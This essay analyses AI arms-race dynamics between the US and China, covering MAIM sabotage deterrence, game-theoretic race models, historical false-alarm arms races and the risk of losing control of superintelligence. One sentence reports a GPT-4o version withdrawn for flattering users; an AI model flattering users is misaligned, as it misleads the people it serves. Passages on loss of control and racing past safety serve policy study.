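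A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. If it didn't like what it found, it might secretly disrupt the training of a model, then carry out cyberattacks openly, and strike data centres only if those measures failed. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to give the rival a chance to back down before the next one.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, because the great powers can already spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects without any treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare such operations. But the ability to sabotage a rival's project deters the rival only if it expects that ability to be used. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems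 to think this way yet. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the contest as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching.

The paper's proposals are meant to make sabotage more predictable. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a consumer service. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them.

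There is a precedent for leaving one's own projects exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the treaty in its study of "Threat of Sabotage", a scenario much like MAIM. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development.

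Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how rivals are likely to behave and suggesting how to make that behaviour less dangerous, and they deny advocating attacks. But their proposals go beyond description. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents MAIM to a wider audience, says that for MAIM to work "the U.S. must make clear" its position on rivals' destabilising projects. Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that states try to bring it about, and someone could accept either without the other. A government that follows the recommendation is threatening an attack, even if it hopes never to make one.

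### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To wreck the rival's AI project, and perhaps go further |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| When the state acts | After the attack begins | Before the rival gains the capability |
| Whether each side can see the trigger | Usually, because satellites and radar detect missile launches | Only partly, because ordinary AI products use the same chips and buildings |
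| What is supposed to keep the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that remain open to sabotage |

The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD, a state can wait until it is attacked, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike (a second-strike capability). A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, since a rival with superintelligence might be able to block any response. Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

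In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD effective, including a clear trigger, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so a state need not prove who attacked it or keep weapons in reserve to respond. They add that MAD has survived even though real conditions often fell short of its assumptions. They are right that MAIM could work differently from MAD, but then the long nuclear peace is poor evidence that MAIM would work.

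Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, on the grounds that states would see a rival's superintelligence as an imminent threat. By the usual definitions, though, it is a standing threat of preventive attack, and the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". MAIM also demands more of the rival than MAD does. Neither superpower had an everyday reason to launch nuclear missiles, but companies routinely train larger models to make money. Each large training run would force the other side to decide again whether it had to attack.

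In Debs and Monteiro's model, such a threat keeps the peace only if the rival can't build in secret. Whether MAIM would prevent attacks or cause them therefore depends largely on how well states can monitor each other's AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But the 2025 strikes ended most inspections of that programme. If sabotage likewise made an AI project harder to monitor, the attacker would know less when deciding whether to attack again.

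### Whether states can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that large data centres, which satellites can find, and chips, which spies can count, are unreliable signs of how close a country is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. Better algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs, and at least a dozen American laboratories might produce them.

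Spying could fill some of the gaps, but a company that finds a foreign agent in its network can't tell whether the agent came to measure its progress or steal its model. Arnold also expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information understating its progress. The other side might then discount honest reassurances too.

If few large training runs are real bids for superintelligence, most alarms could be false even when an intelligence service judges 90% of runs correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 50 is a real bid, and that the service flags 90% of real bids and 10% of ordinary runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag 18 of the 20 real bids and 98 of the 980 ordinary runs, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. If inspections reduced the error rate for ordinary runs to 1%, about 35% of alarms would still be false.

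Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections, which few governments would otherwise be quick to accept. This answers part of Arnold's objection, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence than one that has made no such promise.

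Using the threat to obtain inspections is also circular, as David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections it can't tell which projects are dangerous, so its rival has less reason to take the threat seriously. The state could threaten something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis thinks the rival would have reason to resist such blackmail.

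Barnett and Scher write that MAIM requires a state to be able to detect a dangerous project and respond to it within the rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes three months and an effective response takes two, MAIM can work only when breakout takes more than five months. If better algorithms shorten breakout to four months, the state has to act at least a month earlier, with less evidence.

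Barnett and Scher suggest agreements that would help with both detection and breakout times. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, countries let each other fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory, and similar access could speed up detection. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the signatories scrapped warships. Dismantling data centres or chip factories would similarly lengthen breakout times, though no AI power is eager to do this.

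### Where the red line would be

A state needs to know what would provoke an attack in order to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line be an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation by itself. They say that sabotage would clearly be justified if this were happening in a rival state.

AI could approach that line gradually. Companies already use AI agents to help build new models, and they could hand over a little more of the work each month without any single change seeming to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". Abecassis adds that a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that its developers can improve it after training in ways they did not foresee. The developers might not know when they had crossed the line.

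Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late, because a recursion might produce superintelligence before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the recursion taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier lines if necessary. Abecassis would prefer to restrict chip manufacture or the concentration of chips in data centres. Both are much easier to monitor, but restricting them would also hold back much useful and harmless AI.

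Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney similarly points out that NATO has no clear rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but that Russia would probably send more aircraft if it knew NATO never would.

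Wildeford and Delaney use the same American nuclear policy as evidence against MAIM. If Washington might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American data centre. The ambiguity meant to deter the company building superintelligence could instead deter the saboteur. Another weakness of the comparison with the power grid is that a company could cross a vague line on AI while trying to improve a product, whereas nobody disables a country's electricity in the normal course of business.

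### If sabotage fails or escalates

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, roughly what it would lose if its rival carried out the threat. It may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and its project costs 10. If a rival's sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, the project is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 in expectation, so the threat fails to deter the state. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to give the project a negative expected value. Alternatively, the rival could deter the state by adding a penalty. If successful sabotage came with further damage worth 15, the project would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −2.

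Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough to deter by itself. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and they can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises Abecassis has seen, players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but even missile strikes only slowed development. He admits that this is a limited sample. He concludes that for MAIM to work, states would probably have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

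Sabotage may also become less effective with repetition, because a company can fix each weakness once an attacker has used it. Barnett and Scher ask whether attackers would eventually run out of methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if hacking and covert operations stopped working, a state could maintain deterrence only by threatening missile strikes. Hacking could become harder as AI helps companies find and fix flaws in their own software, and physical sabotage could become harder as surveillance improves.

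Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose a safer method than recursion to avoid provoking an attack. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. They assume here that only a hostile state would protect its AI, but a company might do so to prevent theft, and a government might do so because somebody has threatened sabotage.

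They also argue that escalation is a danger of racing in general, and that it is easier to control when it follows a known series of steps than when it starts with a sudden attack. Delaney agrees that early, limited attacks could show how seriously a state takes a project and leave time for talks. But the target must understand the message. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can ruin a training run even if nobody finds out who did it, but a government won't take it as a warning to change course if the engineers think the cause is an ordinary fault, such as a bad cable.

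Misreading the later steps could have more dangerous results. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Even a limited attack on an empty data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in their sabotage scenario as high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a deterrence regime or an unrestrained race would be more likely to lead to nuclear escalation.

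### If training no longer needs a large target

MAIM works best while advanced AI depends on a few very large sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this dependence to weaken as algorithms and chips improve and engineers learn to train one model across many sites. If the number of chips needed for a given model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years. Many more buildings could hold that number, and a rival would have to watch all of them.

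Hendrycks and Khoja say that today's data centres are large and vulnerable and that protecting them would be slow and expensive. This is a good answer for the near future, but it does not deal with training that has moved elsewhere. An unsigned comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by a co-author of the MAIM paper, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power in large, visible sites because they value the stability that comes from being open to attack. Barnett and Scher similarly mention a possible ban on data centres in bunkers and submarines.

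Such agreements would need inspectors to look for hidden sites, so MAIM would depend on the cooperation it was supposed to make less necessary. Each project would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government, and such a level of security may not exist. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

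### How long it could last

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would be temporary, but hope it would last for some years, until states could replace it with a more stable arrangement based on verification. Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, and treats whether it would last as a separate question. If states couldn't verify that their rivals were complying, each would be tempted to secretly try to build superintelligence first.

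Rehman and colleagues point out that the threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it might be able to prevent the attack altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would begin early and increase gradually, so the state would have no chance to finish without interference. That depends on the rival noticing the project in time.

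Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because even a temporary delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. But deterrence could also make AI less safe, because governments that expect to fight each other with AI may train their systems to seek power over opponents, and such systems could be harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not know which effect would be larger.

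They also observe that leaders must "already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". MAIM is therefore partly a self-fulfilling expectation, since the threat restrains a government only if that government expects others to carry it out. Someone would first have to convince leaders in Washington and Beijing that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. Clark's worry about informing them applies here, because they might accept the motive to attack but not the rules meant to restrain them.

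### A false alarm

Suppose an American company decides to train a much larger version of its commercial assistant, which drafts documents and answers customers' calls. The company links three data centres to train it and tells its researchers to stop publishing until the product is ready. It has no plan to automate AI research. Chinese analysts see the new connections and a sharp rise in electricity use, and they notice that the company's researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. They know that somebody is training a very large model, but not what it is for. American officials know little more, because they regard the project as the company's business.

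The alarm could end here if the company had announced the run's purpose in advance and Chinese analysts could check it. Instead, Beijing orders its hackers to learn more. They find a message saying that AI agents now run "the whole pipeline". The engineer who wrote it meant the software that cleans the training data, but the analysts think it may refer to the company's research, which would mean an intelligence recursion is under way.

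The company detects the hackers and assumes they want to steal its model. To protect it, the company moves the project to an isolated network and hires more guards. Beijing loses its best source and sees a project it already finds suspicious become harder to reach, which Hendrycks and Khoja would count as a sign of hostile intent. Chinese officials could still reconsider if they remembered that their own spying had probably caused the change.

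China's government now privately warns the United States. American officials call the company, which truthfully says that it is building an assistant. The officials relay this answer, but China's leaders know that a government with a secret superintelligence project would say the same thing. An inspection of the company's computer records might settle the matter. The company objects that inspectors would learn its trade secrets, and American officials suspect that China wants those secrets. If the two governments had already agreed on an inspection procedure, with inspectors both could accept, the crisis would probably end here.

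Without one, China secretly corrupts part of the training run. The company's engineers find strange errors, blame a software update and restart from a saved copy, losing nine days. They don't know they were attacked, so Washington doesn't know it has received a second warning. Beijing sees the work resume and concludes that the Americans understood the warning and rejected it. Admitting the sabotage would correct this mistake, but it would also reveal to Washington that China had attacked an American company.

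China then shuts down one of the data centres with a larger cyberattack, which also cuts power to a nearby town. American officials now know that somebody has attacked their country's infrastructure, and they soon suspect China. None of them believes an office assistant could be the reason, so they wonder whether China is about to invade Taiwan. They put American forces on alert and disable two Chinese data centres in return. It looks to Chinese officials as though the United States is willing to risk war to protect its superintelligence.

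The two governments could still avoid further escalation if China said exactly what it feared and promised no more attacks while inspectors examined the project. But it would be politically very difficult for Washington to grant access to a country that had just attacked it. If neither side gives way, China's next option is a missile strike that American officers might mistake for a nuclear attack.

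Waiting would also have exposed the mistake. The company planned to release its assistant two months after the first alarm, and Chinese analysts could then have tried it themselves. But they believed the company was trying to build superintelligence, and they did not think they could wait that long.

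## Racing because a rival is expected to race

Two governments can endanger each other by racing to develop AI, even if nobody attacks a data centre. Suppose one speeds up its AI programme because it expects a rival to do the same. The rival notices and speeds up too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe.

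Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of the problem in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. A peaceful government then has to arm early to be safe, and other states cannot tell it from an aggressor. If defence is easier and the weapons are plainly defensive, as coastal forts are, a state can protect itself without threatening others.

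Nobody knows yet whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more, but it is already hard to tell what an AI programme is for. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, points out that companies do much of the most advanced work on their own timetables. A rival may therefore mistake a commercial decision for a national one. Bluffing is also easy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country could fake an AI advance, and others might then spend heavily trying to copy something that nobody can do.

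### When racing is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a simple game between two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk, without knowing what the other will choose. Exactly one will reach AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

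A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average this gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If the gain is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does.

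Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain from racing alone is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (country 1's payoff comes first):

| c = 10 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If c is 25, it is a coordination game:

| c = 25 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
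|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

Jervis compared this kind of situation to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than catch a hare alone, but each will chase a hare if he thinks the others are about to.

In the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, which is 16/25, or 64%, when c is 25. Suppose both countries want to avoid a race and each is 80% sure that the other will hold back. A belligerent speech then lowers one country's estimate to 60%, so it accelerates, even though the technology and its rival's plans have not changed. Once the rival sees this, its best reply is to accelerate too, and both end up with a payoff of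 35 instead of 60. When c is 10, the threshold is 160%, so no amount of trust would be enough.

Beliefs about timing matter as well. Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Each round without AGI still brings some profit from ordinary AI: C for each country if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace, neither has a reason to break ranks as long as:

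((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c at 10 and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in a given round, restraint holds if C exceeds F by more than about 0.7. If the chance rises to 50%, C has to exceed F by more than 6. Leaders who think AGI is close therefore have less reason to hold back, whether or not they are right.

Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his single-round game, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and adding rounds, "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The two RAND models differ in what each country can do, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a government could find support for either policy in this literature.

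Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington thinks c is 10 and Beijing thinks it is 25, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore not prevent a race.

### Why knowing more can increase the danger

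*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that governments can race more recklessly when they know how far their rivals have come. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

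Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Because each team wins one time in n, the cut also raises the chance that the team itself causes a disaster by δ/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

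With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% |
| Its own skill only | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% |

When every team's skill is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, which is just low enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. The smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it takes, and with a close rival it gives up nearly all of them. More competitors usually make things worse. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60%.

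Public information is sometimes safer than private information. If e and μ are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own skill face a 78% chance of disaster, compared with 67% if they also know each other's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, if they know neither. A later modelling paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same comparison and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

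Armstrong and colleagues consider only accidents, so their result does not refute Kreps's argument that openness would make war less likely. But it suggests that the same disclosure could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of an accident. An American laboratory that learned its Chinese rival was two years behind could take its time over safety tests, but it might skip them if it learned the gap was two weeks.

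### Three races based on false or outdated beliefs

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so physicists who had fled the Nazis had good reason to fear a German bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. In June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the weapons factories needed the workers and materials. The US Army took over the American project that summer.

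In late 1943 the United States set up a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind in Strasbourg, and became convinced that Germany had no bomb and was still trying to get a reactor to work. The following April the mission reached the reactor, which was in a cave at Haigerloch in southwestern Germany and had never sustained a chain reaction.

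This discovery did not stop the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. By then the war with Japan had given the project another purpose, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The Bulletin argues that the physicists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew, but that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed the resources the project used, which came to 0.4% of American economic output in 1944.

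The next false alarm was about missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) recounts that John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the supposed "missile gap".

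| American intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 by the early 1960s |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser quoted in the Bulletin, said the Soviet Union had four missiles and the United States about forty. The Washington Post's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire* contrasts those four with the 200 or more that alarmists had predicted.

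The US Army and Navy rightly doubted the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but officials sidelined their views. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, President Eisenhower understood the nuclear balance more subtly than many of his critics. He had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large Soviet deployment, but the planes had covered only part of the country, and he could not discuss the secret flights in public.

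Officials learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had no lead in long-range missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The false belief in a Soviet lead had thus helped create a real American lead, which gave Khrushchev a reason for the gamble that brought the two countries closest to nuclear war.

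The United States left the biological arms race in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but then secretly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

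Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having given up biological weapons. He believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. Fear was probably not the only motive for the Soviet programme, since Soviet biologists wanted money for their laboratories and some officers may have liked having a weapon that their enemy had given up.

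These examples show that false beliefs can start a race or keep it going, but not how often this happens, because all of them come from a list of known mistakes. A fair count would also include races in which the rival really was racing, as in 1950, when President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb while Soviet scientists were working on one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

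### Whether the United States and China are racing

In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The United States started the original Manhattan Project because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany was not close to building one. Katzke and Futerman noted in December 2024 that the commission's idea had not yet had much effect on policy. Most American politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

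Official language has become more urgent since then. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth writes in it that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He tells staff that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and orders officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact.

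But this is a race to use AI in the armed forces, and the memorandum does not mention AGI, superintelligence or China. It also does not define "alignment", so Hegseth may have meant either making AI do what people intend or agreement between offices. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the memorandum was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, so some of the urgency predates Trump's return to office. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* includes the memorandum among four documents that together define American AI strategy, and describes that strategy as treating AI as a race that can be won. A Chinese official who read all four could reasonably conclude that the United States was racing.

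Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and would profit from the policies they recommend. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

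The United States has not behaved consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that it was in a race for world dominance would presumably not let its rival buy them.

This evidence covers what China says and does in public, and its leaders' private views on AGI are much less certain. The Soviet biological weapons programme also looked modest from outside. But a race to superintelligence would be harder to hide, at least while it needs huge data centres and a large share of China's best engineers. The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but not yet racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is under way.

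### How a race could end in catastrophe

Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition was already weakening safety work in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each adopted a policy under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better procedures might explain some of the change, but Brundage thinks companies with better procedures would have fixed more of the known or easily found flaws before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

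Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies were years away from being able to keep out the best state hackers. A country that cut corners to stay ahead might therefore have its advances stolen by the rival it feared, or by someone more reckless.

Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about losing control of a superintelligent AI. AGI is quicker to build without regard for safety, so a race favors the least careful competitor. A race also leaves less time, money and staff for safety research, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Secrecy would also limit public debate. Even if almost every developer were cautious, one that misjudged the danger could cause a disaster for everyone, and a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. *Racing to the Precipice*, the oldest model of this problem, is named for the same fear.

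A war could start sooner, perhaps without superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of armed forces, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might even automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A government might also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had compromised its forces, so that both sides expected to win. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over the island.

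Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The Cold War's safeguards took decades to develop, and he knows of no public evidence of much preparation for a crisis that moves that fast.

A flash war between today's systems could be an anticipation-driven catastrophe, unlike losing control of a superintelligence. If two armies had deployed unreliable software early because each expected the other to gain a decisive advantage from later AI, the war would happen even if that later AI never arrived. Investigators might well blame only the more ordinary cause, the software itself.

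### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if the two assumptions behind the case for racing are right: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They do not try to show that superintelligence is possible or dangerous. The case for racing depends on the military advantage because, without it, a country could safely come second. It also depends on states understanding what superintelligence could do, because otherwise the country's rival would not be racing.

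For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to bring a very sudden leap in military power and overcome nuclear deterrence. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But if everyone expects a sudden leap, an American project would look to China like a threat to its existence, and China might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

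- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs so much electricity, construction and equipment would be very hard to hide.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

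Racing gains the United States little if China can steal American research, and preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one heavily guarded site would make theft harder, but it would also give China a single target.

Winning the race would still be dangerous. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap that made it decisive would leave very little time to learn how to control it. If its makers kept control, a handful of people would hold power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

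One paper concludes that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

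The 11% threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing were worth 6 to a country that raced alone and 5 to each country if both raced, the threshold would be about 56%. A president who was confident of both winning and controlling the result might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman show that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but they don't show that every rational leader would agree.

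Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. If inspections lowered the chance of China building it to 5%, they would not. The technology is just as dangerous in both cases, and only their expectation about China has changed.

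The argument also has less force against people who make weaker assumptions. Someone might expect AGI to bring a large economic and military advantage, though not a decisive one, and want the United States to get most of it. China would then have less reason to start a war, and the race would be less likely to be self-defeating. Winning would also be less urgent, because coming second would be survivable.

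### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept that mutual restraint would be best and still doubt that it is possible. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by secretly building more of them for two decades, even though a treaty banned them and the United States kept its word. Software is easier to copy and hide than anthrax. If China signed an agreement and cheated, the United States might not find out until China had the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. Sakharov's account of Stalin suggests that some governments cannot be reassured.

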